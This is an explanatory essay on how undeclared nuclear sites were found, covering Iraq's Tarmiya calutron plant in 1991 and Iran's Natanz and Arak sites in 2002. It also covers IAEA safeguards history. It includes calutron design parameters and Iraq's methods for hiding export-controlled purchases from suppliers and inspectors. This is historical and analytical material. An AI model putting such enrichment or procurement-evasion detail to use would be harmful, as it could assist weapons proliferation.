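# Human sources and overhead imagery in the discovery of undeclared nuclear sites

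## What an undeclared nuclear site is and how one can be found

An undeclared nuclear site is a nuclear facility that a state was required to report to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) but did not. The IAEA, founded in 1957 and linked to the United Nations, promotes civilian nuclear energy and sends inspectors to check that states do not turn it to military use. Most states must report their facilities because they belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, under which states without nuclear weapons promised never to make them. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all joined the treaty and all built nuclear facilities in secret. Outsiders learned of these facilities through defectors, exiles, stolen papers, intercepted messages, trade records, and satellite and aerial images. How much each of these sources contributed is still disputed.

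### Two routes to bomb material

A nuclear bomb needs some kilograms of uranium or plutonium in a form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes getting this material as the hardest step in making a bomb, harder than designing or assembling it. This step also takes the largest buildings. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 or 8 kilograms of plutonium as a rough measure of what one bomb requires, though critics think both figures are too high.

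Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier and useless as a bomb's core. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to a few percent for most power reactors and to around 90 percent for a weapon. The two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so a plant has to separate them by their tiny difference in mass, and its method determines what an observer could see from outside.

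Electromagnetic separation sends a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ions more sharply. It takes enormous amounts of electricity. Davis and Kay helped to inspect one such plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and described it in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992). Its main hall measured about 80 by 120 metres, a 175-megawatt substation fed the site, and the chemistry buildings had massive air filters. With all its separators running as designed, the plant would have produced enough uranium for one or two bombs a year. A gas centrifuge plant separates the lighter uranium by spinning uranium gas in rows of fast rotors. It uses a small fraction of that power, and its halls can pass for a warehouse or a light factory. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material once their operators rearrange them.

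The plutonium route needs two plants, a reactor and a reprocessing plant. In the reactor, some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Workers at the reprocessing plant then dissolve the spent fuel and extract the plutonium chemically, working by remote control behind thick walls because the fuel is highly radioactive. The reactor can be small. Norman Wulf, a former American arms control official, put the output of North Korea's 5-megawatt reactor at roughly a bomb's worth of plutonium a year in Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540* (2005), a recorded discussion among people who had negotiated and run the inspection system. But a running reactor has to release heat, usually into a river, a lake or a cooling tower, and this is hard to hide from above, though a builder can bury the pipes.

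Both routes also need people and protection. Davis and Kay estimated that the whole Iraqi programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, any of whom might talk to a foreigner. Analysts can infer from fences, guard posts and anti-aircraft guns that a building is important, but a careful state can do without them. Tarmiya had no visible air defences or rings of fencing, and its power arrived by underground cable. The Iraqis had instead closed the entire surrounding area to outsiders.

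### Why inspectors did not look for secret plants

The IAEA's checks are called safeguards. In 1971 it drew up a model agreement, INFCIRC/153, for states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the agreements it then signed follow that model closely. The system works much like an audit. A state lists its nuclear plants and keeps accounts of the uranium and plutonium in each. Inspectors visit, count and weigh containers, take samples and compare the results with the accounts. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for", and a large one may mean that someone has diverted material to a weapon.

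Inspectors have no books to audit for a plant that a state leaves off its list of declared sites. They also could not easily detect uranium being diverted to it, because the IAEA's model agreement exempts mining and ore processing. The agreement also tells the agency to request the minimum of information, avoid undue interference in a state's nuclear industry, and concentrate on "certain strategic points", meaning agreed places inside a plant where material passes or sits. David Fischer, a former assistant director general of the IAEA, wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1997) that audits of declared plants could in principle provide evidence of a secret one, because a large unexplained loss would suggest that it was receiving the material. He also thought that the accounting had become an obsession, for which he had coined the word "mufomania", and that it drew attention away from the likelier danger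 that a state would run a separate secret chain of plants without touching its declared material.

Baker, who studied nuclear inspection for lessons about monitoring AI, collected specialists' explanations for why the negotiators left this gap and noted that most were given without much evidence. One is that few states seemed able to build a complete fuel cycle on their own, which was true at the time but later changed. The others are that the IAEA had no good method for finding hidden plants, that governments would not let inspectors go wherever they liked, and that national intelligence agencies would find secret plants anyway.

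Myron Kratzer, who represented the United States in the treaty talks, recalled in the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory discussion that West Germany feared inspectors would take its industrial secrets and interfere with its power stations. Germany had leverage because nobody thought the treaty could succeed without Germany. The idea of strategic points came out of separate talks between German and American officials. Cost mattered too. American studies in the 1950s had concluded that thoroughly inspecting one large plutonium or enrichment complex would take hundreds of inspectors.

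Fischer wrote that he and his colleagues had speculated about clandestine plants as early as the 1960s. They considered finding such plants a job for national spy services, whose discoveries would trigger a "special inspection", a visit that the agreement allows outside the routine schedule. The IAEA long held this view. Baker quotes a 1983 agency publication that called it "probable" that such services would detect any significant undeclared facility.

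Richard Hooper, who later ran the IAEA's reform of safeguards, said in the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory discussion that what had been assumed "never happened." Outside governments did not provide information in a form that could justify a special inspection, he said, and the agency made no extensive use of any such information until Iraq in 1991. According to Davis and Kay, governments would not have offered the IAEA intelligence before the Gulf War, and the agency, whose directors had a policy of not working with intelligence services, would probably have turned it down.

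Lawyers still disagree about whether the gap lay in the agreements or only in how the IAEA applied them. The model agreement covers "all source or special fissionable material" in a state's peaceful activities and does not mention whether the state has declared it. Kratzer called the later narrowing to declared material "the mystery of safeguards". The record of the 1970 talks also supports his view, since Japan's delegate described escalating steps ending in access "at any time in any place". Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, takes a similar view in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, noting that the agency's governing bodies reaffirmed the wider duty between 1991 and 1993. Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014) rejects this reading, arguing that for two decades neither IAEA officials nor member states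 understood the agency's powers that way.

The wording favours Kratzer and Rockwood, but the two camps agree on what inspectors did. Hooper recalled that for twenty years the IAEA assumed that a state's first list was complete, and that it first tested such a list in South Africa in 1992. Many states have since accepted the Additional Protocol, which was drafted after the discoveries in Iraq and gives inspectors more information and wider access. But Baker concludes that the IAEA still learns of suspect places mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies.

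### What each kind of source can show

A tip from an intelligence agency may rest on an agent's report, an intercepted call, a satellite picture or a mix of these, and officials seldom say which. Anyone comparing the sources must first work out which ones each tip relied on.

Human sources are people, such as defectors, agents, exiles and whistleblowers, who pass direct or second-hand knowledge to outsiders. Someone who has worked in a building can explain what the machines inside are for, who ordered them and what the managers plan to do next. A source may even know about a plant before construction begins. But secret programmes divide up their work, so an electrician may know how a hall is wired but only guess at what it produces. A defector's knowledge also starts to go out of date the day he leaves. Sources also have their own interests, and may want asylum, money or the fall of the government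 they describe. Their listeners often cannot check the story without exposing them.

Stolen records are documents, photographs or computer files taken from a programme without authorisation. They should be counted separately from human sources, even though a person usually has to steal them, because they can be wrong in different ways. A floor plan does not depend on anyone's memory, and it holds dimensions and dates that few witnesses could recite. But it may be forged, and the accused state will nearly always say that it is. A genuine plan may also describe something that was never built. Human sources and stolen records together make up inside information.

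Intercepted communications can reveal who gives the orders, which organisations work together and how worried they are about discovery. But intelligence agencies need to know whose calls to intercept, which often requires a lead from another source. People in secret programmes are also careful about what they say on the telephone, and a conversation about "the project" may not reveal its purpose or location.

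Procurement data are records of what a state buys, such as export licences, shipping papers, suppliers' order books and records of seized cargo. They can reveal a state's nuclear ambitions years before a plant exists. Iraqi officials told inspectors that they had dropped gaseous diffusion, an enrichment method, partly because buying the equipment for it would have attracted attention. They chose electromagnetic separation instead. Davis and Kay found that the materials, machine tools and electronics for this method were all uncontrolled goods that any research laboratory could buy, so only the quantities might have looked odd. Trade records also tend to lead to a buyer, often a front company, whose address is rarely that of the plant.

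By contrast, overhead imagery, meaning pictures taken from satellites or aircraft, shows exactly where a site is and needs nobody's cooperation. How much an analyst can learn from a picture depends first on its resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. At 10 metres per pixel, a hall the size of Tarmiya's covers 8 by 12 pixels, enough to show that something large stands there. At 1 metre per pixel, it covers 80 by 120, and the analyst can make out the outline, the annexes and the roads. Making out vehicles and roof vents requires even finer resolution.

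Revisit time, the interval between one picture of a place and the next, also matters. Analysts can learn most about a building during construction, when its foundations, thick walls and heavy equipment are visible from above. If no satellite takes a usable picture before the roof goes on, they lose that chance. A long interval also helps a state that knows the satellites' timetable, because its workers can move things under cover before each pass. Archives partly make up for this, because an analyst who receives a tip can go back to pictures from earlier years that nobody had reason to study at the time.

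Overhead images cannot show the machines under a roof. If the site is in a tunnel, they cannot show the shape of the hall either, only the entrances, the heap of excavated rock, the roads and perhaps some ventilation shafts. Analysts therefore rely on indirect signs. Baker lists a building's size, location, security, installations and heat, which is visible in infrared images or on roofs where snow does not settle. He treats all of these signs as suggestive rather than decisive. An arms factory can share most of them with an enrichment plant.

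### The stages of a discovery, and the claim about them

The discovery of an undeclared nuclear site usually has four stages, and different sources may be responsible for each.

The first lead is the first piece of information that makes anyone look at a particular place. A report that a country wants centrifuges does not qualify, because it doesn't point to a location. Identification means establishing what the place is for. Confirmation is independent evidence that the identification is right. Two reports that come from the same defector are not independent, so they don't confirm each other. The best confirmation often comes from inspectors, who can wipe surfaces at the site and test the dust for particles of uranium or plutonium. Disclosure is when inspectors or the public are told about the site. Its date is the easiest to establish, and it is the stage that newspapers report, so whoever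 makes the announcement tends to get credit for the whole discovery, even when a government has been watching the site for years.

A common view is that satellites mostly confirm what insiders have already revealed. The strong version is that insiders supply the first lead and imagery only confirms it. The weak version is that imagery may reveal a place first but seldom shows what it is for without inside information.

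The strong form of the claim is that the first lead to a site comes from inside information, while the weak form is that imagery seldom establishes what a building is for without inside help. If an analyst spots a strange building in the desert and stolen photographs later prove it to be a reactor, the case contradicts the strong form but fits the weak one. A case counts against the weak form only if imagery establishes the building's purpose without inside help, and it would take several such cases to overturn it. Intercepts and procurement data complicate the count because they are neither inside information nor imagery. If a customs record supplied the first lead, the strong form fails for that site, but the lead can't be credited to imagery either.

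## Iraq, 1991: the electromagnetic enrichment plants

In 1991 the IAEA learned that Iraq, a treaty member whose declared reactors it had inspected twice a year, had spent about a decade developing its own ways to enrich uranium. The discovery took roughly six months, from a chance air strike on the Tarmiya plant early in the Gulf War to an Iraqi declaration on 7 July. The United States had reconnaissance pictures of Tarmiya before any known defector described it, but analysts did not realise it was an electromagnetic separation plant because hardly anyone believed a country would still use that method.

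### How a calutron works

A calutron is an electromagnetic separator that produces material in quantity. The name comes from the University of California, where physicists developed the machine during the Second World War. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) describes its main parts as a source, a magnet and a receiver. The source turns the uranium in solid uranium tetrachloride into ions, which are electrically charged atoms. A high voltage accelerates a beam of these ions into a vacuum tank between the poles of a large magnet, and the magnetic field bends their paths into circles. All the ions have the same energy, so the heavier ones have slightly more momentum and follow slightly wider circles. After half a turn, the two isotopes are far enough apart for separate pockets, usually made of graphite, to catch them.

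The gap between them is small. In a half-turn machine it equals

R × m / M

where R is the radius of the circle, m is the difference in mass between the isotopes and M is their average mass. The formula follows from the fact that the radius of an ion's path grows with the square root of its mass. Uranium-238 is about 1.3 percent heavier than uranium-235, so its circle is about 0.6 percent wider. With a radius of one metre, which Iraq chose for its larger machines, the gap is 100 × 3/238, or about 1.26 centimetres.

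The beam also spreads as it travels. If ions leave the source at more than about 6.4 degrees to either side of the centre line, the isotopes overlap at the receiver. Raising the current makes this worse, so designers must trade output against purity. Erkman and colleagues put the practical limit at about 100 milliamperes per machine, and the product of one pass at 10 to 20 percent uranium-235, far short of bomb grade. By their estimate, making 50 kilograms of uranium-235 a year would take at least 1,000 separators, plus about 300 smaller ones to enrich the product again. The machines work in batches, and between runs workers have to extract the uranium from the collectors chemically and clean the tank to recover uranium that missed them.

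### Why experts had dismissed it

The United States used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then gave them up once gaseous diffusion worked. By the mid-1950s it had published nearly all the technical details. There was little to protect, since other laboratory instruments work on the same principles, and officials thought no country would choose calutrons to make uranium for weapons. Decades later, American analysts still discounted calutrons as slow and inefficient, and most experts expected Iraq to use centrifuges, according to the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991).

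This judgement rested on the technology of the 1940s. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, objected that computers and particle accelerators had since transformed what the method could do, if the builder did not care about cost. Iraq also had cheap electricity, including large hydroelectric stations that stood idle much of the time. Its engineers started from published American data and improved on it. According to Davis and Kay, they raised the current of their ion sources from 0.5 milliamperes to 150 in the production version and used microprocessor controls to shorten the idle time between runs. Davis and Kay thought an important reason intelligence agencies and independent experts had underestimated the method was that they did not allow for such gains.

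The agencies also assumed that they would spot early on any project that was so large and used so much electricity, according to an article from the Middle East Policy Council. This probably made the mistake harder to correct, because analysts were not looking for calutrons and could then take the lack of sightings as evidence that there were none.

At least one outsider realised early that Iraq wanted calutrons. In 1979 an Iraqi engineer visited CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva, and asked detailed questions about the construction of a large magnet. Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who led Iraq's bomb programme and had done research at CERN, had sent him. Andre Gsponer, who worked on the same experiment, heard about the visit and inferred its purpose. He named Iraq in a document for the 1980 conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but by his account nobody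 wanted to listen.

Gsponer later argued that Western agencies must have known as well and only pretended to be surprised in 1991. The evidence for this is thin. The physicist in charge of the magnet saw nothing significant in the visit, because the information was already in the scientific literature, and Iraq eventually chose a different magnet design. The engineer's questions were significant only to a listener who knew how a calutron worked and thought a country might build one.

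### How Iraq disguised the work

Iraq needed foreign goods and foreign builders, and either could have exposed the programme. Jafar arranged the buying so that no supplier would learn enough to guess its purpose. *EMIS Procurement*, published in 2003 in the Institute for Science and International Security's Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, reconstructs the method, largely from Iraqi officials' statements. Tarmiya's magnets required about 10,000 tonnes of soft iron, and Iraq bought 3,600 tonnes of it from European companies. One foundry received an order for six large pieces from an Iraqi state electrical company and, at about the same time, an order from another European company for 28 pieces, six of which had identical specifications. The foundry supplied the iron in rough form, and workers in Iraq machined it into its final, more revealing shape.

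Tarmiya also needed almost 1,500 high-voltage power supplies. Buying that many might have alerted the suppliers' governments, so Iraq bought about 40 in small lots from seven companies and copied some of them. It told an American manufacturer that six units were for radio-frequency heating and testing components, though five of them had the voltage stability that calutrons require. It bought graphite one grade below the nuclear standard to avoid export permits. The Iraqis worried most about their orders for hollow copper conductors, which were so specialised that the Finnish supplier might have guessed their use, but the company apparently never raised suspicions.

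A Yugoslav state company designed and built Tarmiya between 1986 and 1990. Its engineers worked at the site for years and might have made good human sources, but they did not know what they were building. Iraqi managers told them that the halls would hold heavy machine tools for making military equipment, which also explained the electricity supply. The engineers drew up the plans in an Iraqi office, and the drawings never left it. Once they handed over a group of finished buildings, they could not go back in, so they never saw a calutron. They noticed that their Iraqi supervisor often had to consult someone else on technical matters, and guessed that another company, probably from Western Europe, was supplying the technology.

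### The air strike and the first inspection

Tarmiya was complete on the outside by January 1991, according to *Nuclear*, a report by the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion. Davis and Kay write that during the 1991 war analysts thought the site might be a centrifuge plant or missile factory. They do not say what first drew attention to it.

Early in the war, an American plane diverted from another mission hit Tarmiya's largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people removing equipment. Analysts did not know what the building was for, but the evacuation convinced them that it was important. Large air raids then destroyed the plant, as well as a site in northern Iraq, Ash Sharqat, where Iraq was building a copy of Tarmiya from the same plans. Iraqi officials later said that Ash Sharqat was meant to replace Tarmiya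 if Iraq lost it, or to double production.

Kay elsewhere listed the two plants among Iraq's deceptions, saying that Iraq had deliberately made buildings with the same design and purpose look different. This is hard to reconcile with his and Davis's description of the plants as identical. The terrain may explain part of the discrepancy. It forced the builders to spread Ash Sharqat over three widely separated areas, so its layout differed from Tarmiya's even where the buildings matched.

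After the war the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare all its nuclear weapons material and the plants for making it, and told the IAEA to check. Iraq replied in April that it had no such material, then admitted to having some. The first inspectors arrived on 14 May. At Tuwaitha, the main nuclear research centre, they found wrecked buildings stripped of equipment. Some buildings were damaged further after the bombing, and debris from elsewhere covered traces of the earlier work.

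The Iraqis told the inspectors that Tarmiya was a factory for electrical transformers. Thorne reports that the inspectors doubted this because of the site's huge electrical load and its many identical distribution cabinets. The main hall alone had 132 one-megawatt transformers, housed in the buildings on either side. The inspectors could rule out a centrifuge plant or a missile factory, but four of the five major buildings had never held any process equipment, and the use of the fifth remained unclear. They left Iraq on 22 May with photographs but without a firm answer about the site's purpose.

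### The defector

During that first inspection, an Iraqi who had worked on the nuclear programme fled the country. The Los Angeles Times' *Important Iraq Nuclear Facilities Survived, Defector Says* described him as a senior scientist who had reportedly driven to an American checkpoint in northern Iraq and asked for asylum. Davis and Kay describe an electrical engineer, and the New York Times an engineer, but the timing suggests that all three are describing the same man. He told the Americans that important nuclear facilities had survived the bombing and that Iraq had a huge electromagnetic separation project. A radio report of his debriefing also mentioned deeply buried bunkers, though the two large separation plants were above ground.

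Experts who had worked on America's wartime calutrons then examined the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya, and its purpose became much clearer. Davis and Kay write that the defector's testimony made the puzzle "much easier" to piece together, which leaves open whether the inspectors could have solved it without him. They write that the power supply and layout of the main hall pointed to electromagnetic separation, but do not make clear whether anyone had drawn that conclusion before the defector spoke. In Thorne's account, the word "calutron" comes up only after the first team has left.

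Analysts had picked out Tarmiya, and bombers had destroyed it, months before the defector arrived. The site therefore counts against the strong form of the claim about insiders, unless an unnamed agent had pointed analysts to it. It fits the weak form much better, because analysts had drawn two wrong conclusions from the images and the right one became clear only with an insider's help.

Some reports describe an earlier clue from uranium traces on the clothing of hostages Iraq had freed. Neither Davis and Kay nor Thorne mentions it in their accounts of the discovery. Without firmer evidence, it should not count as a first lead.

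### The trucks at Fallujah

Calutrons are hard to move without being seen. One of Iraq's separator magnets, with its coil, measured about 5.5 metres across and weighed over 50 tons. At the end of May, Hussein Kamel, the minister in charge of the programme, ordered his staff to collect all equipment and documents that would show treaty violations, and they moved these to various hiding places. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha immediately after the first inspectors left. Over the following weeks, observers saw more than 20 such discs on trucks, and another 50 to 80 trucks carrying boxed equipment under covers.

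On 23 June, a second inspection team looking for the enrichment equipment reached a military facility at Abu Gharaib, where the Iraqis refused to let it in. The inspectors photographed boxes through the fence and heard heavy machinery moving inside. The Iraqis opened the gates three days later, after protests from the United Nations, but the facility was empty.

The Iraqis had received at least six hours' notice of each earlier attempt, but on 28 June the inspectors arrived without warning at a military transport compound at Fallujah, west of Baghdad. Guards again refused them entry but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Two inspectors drove some 30 kilometres around the compound to catch up with them. Thorne writes that the drivers had left in such a hurry that several trucks had stalled and much of the equipment was only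 partly covered. Iraqi security men fired on the inspectors who took photographs, then stopped and searched them, but the inspectors kept the film. The Iraqis later assembled a different convoy at Fallujah and let the team inspect it. The team took two days to establish that it did not contain the equipment in the photographs.

A UN delegation that included Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, then went to Baghdad but got no immediate concession. On 7 July, as the threat of tighter sanctions grew, Iraq declared electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical enrichment programmes and work on separating plutonium. It also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. Most of the equipment was buried at scattered places in the desert. The Iraqis had tried to blow up some of the magnets, but the metal was too thick.

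Iraq still denied that it had tried to design a bomb. In September inspectors searched two buildings in central Baghdad and found papers on weapon design, along with records of the programme's staff and purchases. A Pentagon official told the New York Times that a recent defector, one of at least three since the war, had led the inspectors to the building and the exact room. Davis and Kay write that the target "had been known for some time". Both accounts can be true if earlier intelligence had identified the building and the defector identified the room. Iraqi forces held the team in a parking lot for four days to get the documents back, but the inspectors eventually took some 70,000 pages to Vienna.

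These documents connected the weapons programme to Al Atheer, a site south of Baghdad that American aircraft had already bombed and inspectors had already visited. In October Iraq admitted that it had built the site for weapons work, but it still concealed much of its centrifuge programme. Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan in 1995, and inspectors then obtained about half a million pages, along with centrifuge materials, from a hiding place on a chicken farm. Reports from other Iraqi defectors before the 2003 war proved much less reliable.

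### What the plants could have produced

When the bombing started, Tarmiya had 8 separators running and 17 in assembly. Its main hall had room for 70, and a smaller building was to hold 20 more for the final step to weapons-grade uranium. Installation had begun in January 1990 at about one machine a month, a pace that would not have filled the main hall until around 1996.

Davis and Kay calculated that at full design performance the plant would have made 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. The Institute for Science and International Security gives a lower figure of 10 to 15 kilograms from natural uranium, but 40 to 50 if Iraq had obtained slightly enriched uranium. Iraq said it had looked for such uranium abroad and that Brazil had refused to supply it.

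Actual production was far smaller. Iraq declared about 600 grams of uranium averaging 4 percent uranium-235, and less than a gram of material above 10 percent. The designers had counted on each separator working 55 percent of the time, but the one Davis and Kay describe worked 15 to 25 percent of the time. Davis and Kay were unsure whether Iraq could have brought all 70 separators up to standard, though they thought highly of its engineers, who had already worked through the relevant problems on prototypes.

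Estimates of the workforce also vary widely. Davis and Kay's figures add up to 27,000 people, experts told the New York Times in 1991 that it was 10,000 or more, and the Iraq Survey Group put it at several thousand. The larger figures may include builders and workers at supplier factories, but even the smallest means that thousands of people had some connection with the secret work.

### Seen but misread

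According to the Federation of American Scientists, the American target list contained two nuclear targets on 16 January 1991, just before the bombing began. Inspectors later found more than 20 sites connected with Iraq's nuclear programme and called 16 of them main facilities. Comparing these figures exaggerates how much American analysts had missed.

American target lists could place a nuclear site under another heading. In September 1990 the American military command for the region listed Al Qaim and Akashat as sites connected with chemical or biological weapons. Both were part of Iraq's uranium supply, and a plant at Al Qaim extracted uranium from phosphate ore. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that agencies categorised targets inconsistently and sometimes went by a site's main activity. The list also grew during the war. The Iraq Survey Group found that by the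 end of the war bombers had hit nearly all the key sites for processing nuclear material or researching weapons.

The main exceptions were two centrifuge sites, Al Furat and Rashdiya. The Survey Group wrote that the Americans had found neither, but this can only mean that they had not recognised them as nuclear. A Pentagon spokesman said in the Los Angeles Times (1991) that Al Furat had escaped attack because analysts thought it was "a general industrial facility", so they knew of the buildings but misjudged their purpose, as they had at Tarmiya. No similar explanation is on record for Rashdiya, a research centre in a district of Baghdad, and analysts may never have singled it out.

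Iraq had worked to encourage such mistakes. The United States had given it satellite intelligence during its war with Iran in the 1980s, so the Iraqis had a good idea of what American cameras could see. The methods Kay lists include putting up buildings inside other buildings and disguising whether a site was operating. Iraq also reduced the emissions from Tuwaitha and Tarmiya. Burying the power cable at Tarmiya was especially useful, because overhead lines would have hinted at how much electricity the site used. Analysts therefore misread the sites partly because cameras could not pick up some of the evidence. But more detail alone would not have corrected the mistakes, because analysts were not considering calutrons as a possible explanation.

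Tuwaitha was different because IAEA inspectors visited the site. The buildings they inspected covered little more than a quarter of it, and Iraqi escorts led them along set routes that kept the secret laboratories out of view. After the war, the agency received aerial photographs and learned for the first time of many buildings that its inspectors had never entered. Such photographs could have raised questions years earlier if the agency had obtained them and felt free to ask.

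### How the IAEA changed its methods

The inspections in Iraq ended the IAEA's refusal to use intelligence. Davis and Kay describe how governments supplied information from agents and overhead imagery. Officials used it to choose targets and give a reason for visiting each, then used the inspectors' findings to help choose the next ones. The agency went on to use intelligence elsewhere. In February 1993 its board of governors, the group of member states that supervises it, looked at American satellite pictures of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. When sharp commercial satellite pictures became available around 2000, the agency began buying its own and hired analysts to study them, which let it check a government's tip against images that government had not selected.

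The agency also adopted environmental sampling, the testing of dust that inspectors wipe from surfaces. A mass spectrometer can measure the isotopes in a particle only a thousandth of a millimetre wide. It sorts ions with electric or magnetic fields, much as a calutron does, but uses minute amounts of material. A particle with 4 percent or 90 percent uranium-235 can only come from enriched material. Someone may have carried it in on imported equipment, but the state then has to explain where it came from. Sampling could have exposed some of the work at Tuwaitha, where Iraq enriched small amounts of uranium in a complex that inspectors visited. It would have been less useful from outside the fence at Tarmiya, where filters held back particles.

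In the mid-1990s the IAEA began regular sampling in places that its existing agreements let inspectors enter. Wider powers required states' consent, and in 1997 the board approved the model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must describe every building on its nuclear sites, a requirement that would have covered the part of Tuwaitha that inspectors never saw. It must also report uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of certain equipment, including electromagnetic separators. Inspectors can ask for access to any place on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also ask to take environmental samples outside declared sites.

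These powers are still much weaker than the ones inspectors had in Iraq, where the Security Council, under the terms that ended the war, had given them the right to enter any facility and stop all traffic in and out. The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and the IAEA can use it against a secret plant elsewhere in a country only if it knows which place to ask about.

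## Natanz, 2002: the exile group's announcement

Iran had not accepted the Additional Protocol when it began building a large centrifuge plant near Natanz, in central Iran, around 2000. The public learned of the site on 14 August 2002, when an Iranian exile group described it at a press conference in Washington. American officials had probably suspected the site for months by then, and Israeli officials say their own service discovered it first. The first lead may have come from satellites and trade records, although many later accounts credit the exiles with finding Natanz.

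### What the exiles announced

The group was the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI). Its Washington office still calls it Iran's "parliament-in-exile" in press notices such as *NCRI to Reveal New Information on Iran Regime’s Terror Network* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a Washington research institute, called it the political arm of the Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK) and noted that the State Department listed both as terrorist organisations. The MEK had joined the revolution that overthrew the Shah in 1979, but within a few years it was fighting the clerics who had taken power (Hersh, *Our Men In Iran?*). The NCRI wanted the Iranian government to fall, so it had a motive to make the nuclear programme sound as alarming as possible.

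In *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects* (2002), the group's spokesman, Alireza Jafarzadeh, placed the Natanz site 40 kilometres south-east of Kashan, on the old highway from the city, opposite a village called Deh-Zireh. He said Iran's Atomic Energy Organization had disguised it as a project to stop the spread of the desert. According to Jafarzadeh, two construction companies, which he named, had started work two years earlier and were due to finish the buildings in three months. He said a front company called Kala-Electric bought the equipment, and he gave its street address in Tehran and the name of its director, who also ran the Natanz project. He also described a quarrel with the local governor's office, which had received no information about the site, and said guards had refused to let in the province's deputy governor.

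The second site was near Arak, also in central Iran, where Jafarzadeh said the Atomic Energy Organization had been working on a heavy water project since 1996. Heavy water is water enriched in deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. Some reactors use it to slow neutrons, which lets them run on natural uranium. Such reactors are well suited to making plutonium. Jafarzadeh said the plant was on a river bank because it needed a lot of water, and he named another front company, Mesbah Energy, as its manager.

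The group was right about the places and the two companies, which the UN Security Council sanctioned in 2006 as suppliers to Natanz and Arak, but it was wrong about the purpose of Natanz. Jafarzadeh's prepared text called the site only a "nuclear facility". The next day, Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002) reported that the group's officials had described it as a nuclear fuel production plant and research laboratory. The group repeated the description that December in *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002), writing that Iran had built Natanz to produce nuclear fuel and supply reactors.

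How serious the mistake was depends on what the group meant. Most reactor fuel must be enriched, so an enrichment plant could loosely be called part of fuel production. For this reason, Paul Kerr, an analyst at the Arms Control Association, judged the announcement "largely" correct in *Exiles and Iran Intel*. But the usual meaning would be a factory that turns uranium into pellets and loads them into rods, which is much less dangerous. Either way, the exiles did not mention centrifuges, the most important fact about the site.

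The group's December report gave more detail about the buildings, describing two halls of about 2.5 hectares each, some 8 metres underground and protected by 2.5 metres of concrete. Each hall would have had more than twice the floor area of the main hall at Tarmiya. Some of the group's other figures are less believable, such as a fenced area of 100,000 hectares (1,000 square kilometres).

### The commercial images

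According to *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* (Albright and Hinderstein 2002), the Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group in Washington, used the exiles' August announcement to locate both areas. It then bought pictures of them from DigitalGlobe, an American satellite company. The institute published the results on 12 December 2002, and CNN broadcast the pictures the same day.

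Arak was the easier of the two to identify. The exiles wrote that the plant would use a process in which water runs down through tall towers while hydrogen sulphide gas rises through it. In the cold towers, deuterium passes from the gas into the water, and repeating this brings the water to about 15 percent heavy water. Distillation then raises it to 99.8 percent. The process needs rows of towers, which the exiles put at 48 metres high and 3 metres wide, too tall to hide under an ordinary roof. Albright and Hinderstein wrote that their study of the photograph had "confirmed" that the site appeared to be a heavy water plant under construction. They could not find a reactor that would use its product. Iran's existing reactors needed little or no heavy water, so the plant suggested that Iran planned to build a reactor that needed it.

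Albright and Hinderstein were more cautious about Natanz. They thought it was unlikely to be a fuel fabrication plant but might be an enrichment plant, and they judged from the buildings that such a plant would most likely use centrifuges. Hinderstein, speaking on CNN, became the first person to publicly identify Natanz as a centrifuge site. This considerably corrected the exiles' account, but it was based on more than the image. Albright and Hinderstein also cited "other sources", some of them confidential, and they already knew from the exiles that the Atomic Energy Organization was building the site. Without that knowledge, someone who came across the same halls would have had many more possibilities to consider.

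The next day, the State Department's spokesman, Boucher (2002), said in *Briefing by Spokesperson Richard Boucher on Developments in Iran’s Nuclear Program* that the commercial images showed a service road, several small structures and perhaps three large ones under construction below ground level. Workers were already covering some of them with earth. He concluded that Iran "clearly intended to harden and bury that facility" and had probably never meant to declare it. Referring to commercial images let him describe the site publicly without revealing anything about American spy satellites.

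The images supported the first conclusion better than the second. A government might bury a plant to protect it from bombs as well as to hide it, and Israel had destroyed an Iraqi reactor from the air in 1981. By December, earth over the roofs could no longer keep the location secret. Better evidence that Iran had wanted secrecy came later from Rouhani, its chief nuclear negotiator. In *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier* (2005), he told an Iranian audience that the programme was never supposed to be in the open, "but in any case, the spies exposed it".

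Iran had a legal defence, however. The rules that applied to it required a state to provide information about a new plant only six months before bringing in nuclear material, and Albright and Hinderstein noted that the plant did not appear to be operating. Iran had not accepted the stricter rule, which other states accepted in the 1990s, requiring design information six months before construction began. Strictly speaking, the unfinished halls at Natanz were therefore not yet an undeclared site in August 2002. The violations that the IAEA later established concerned other work and material that Iran should have reported.

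### What American agencies already knew

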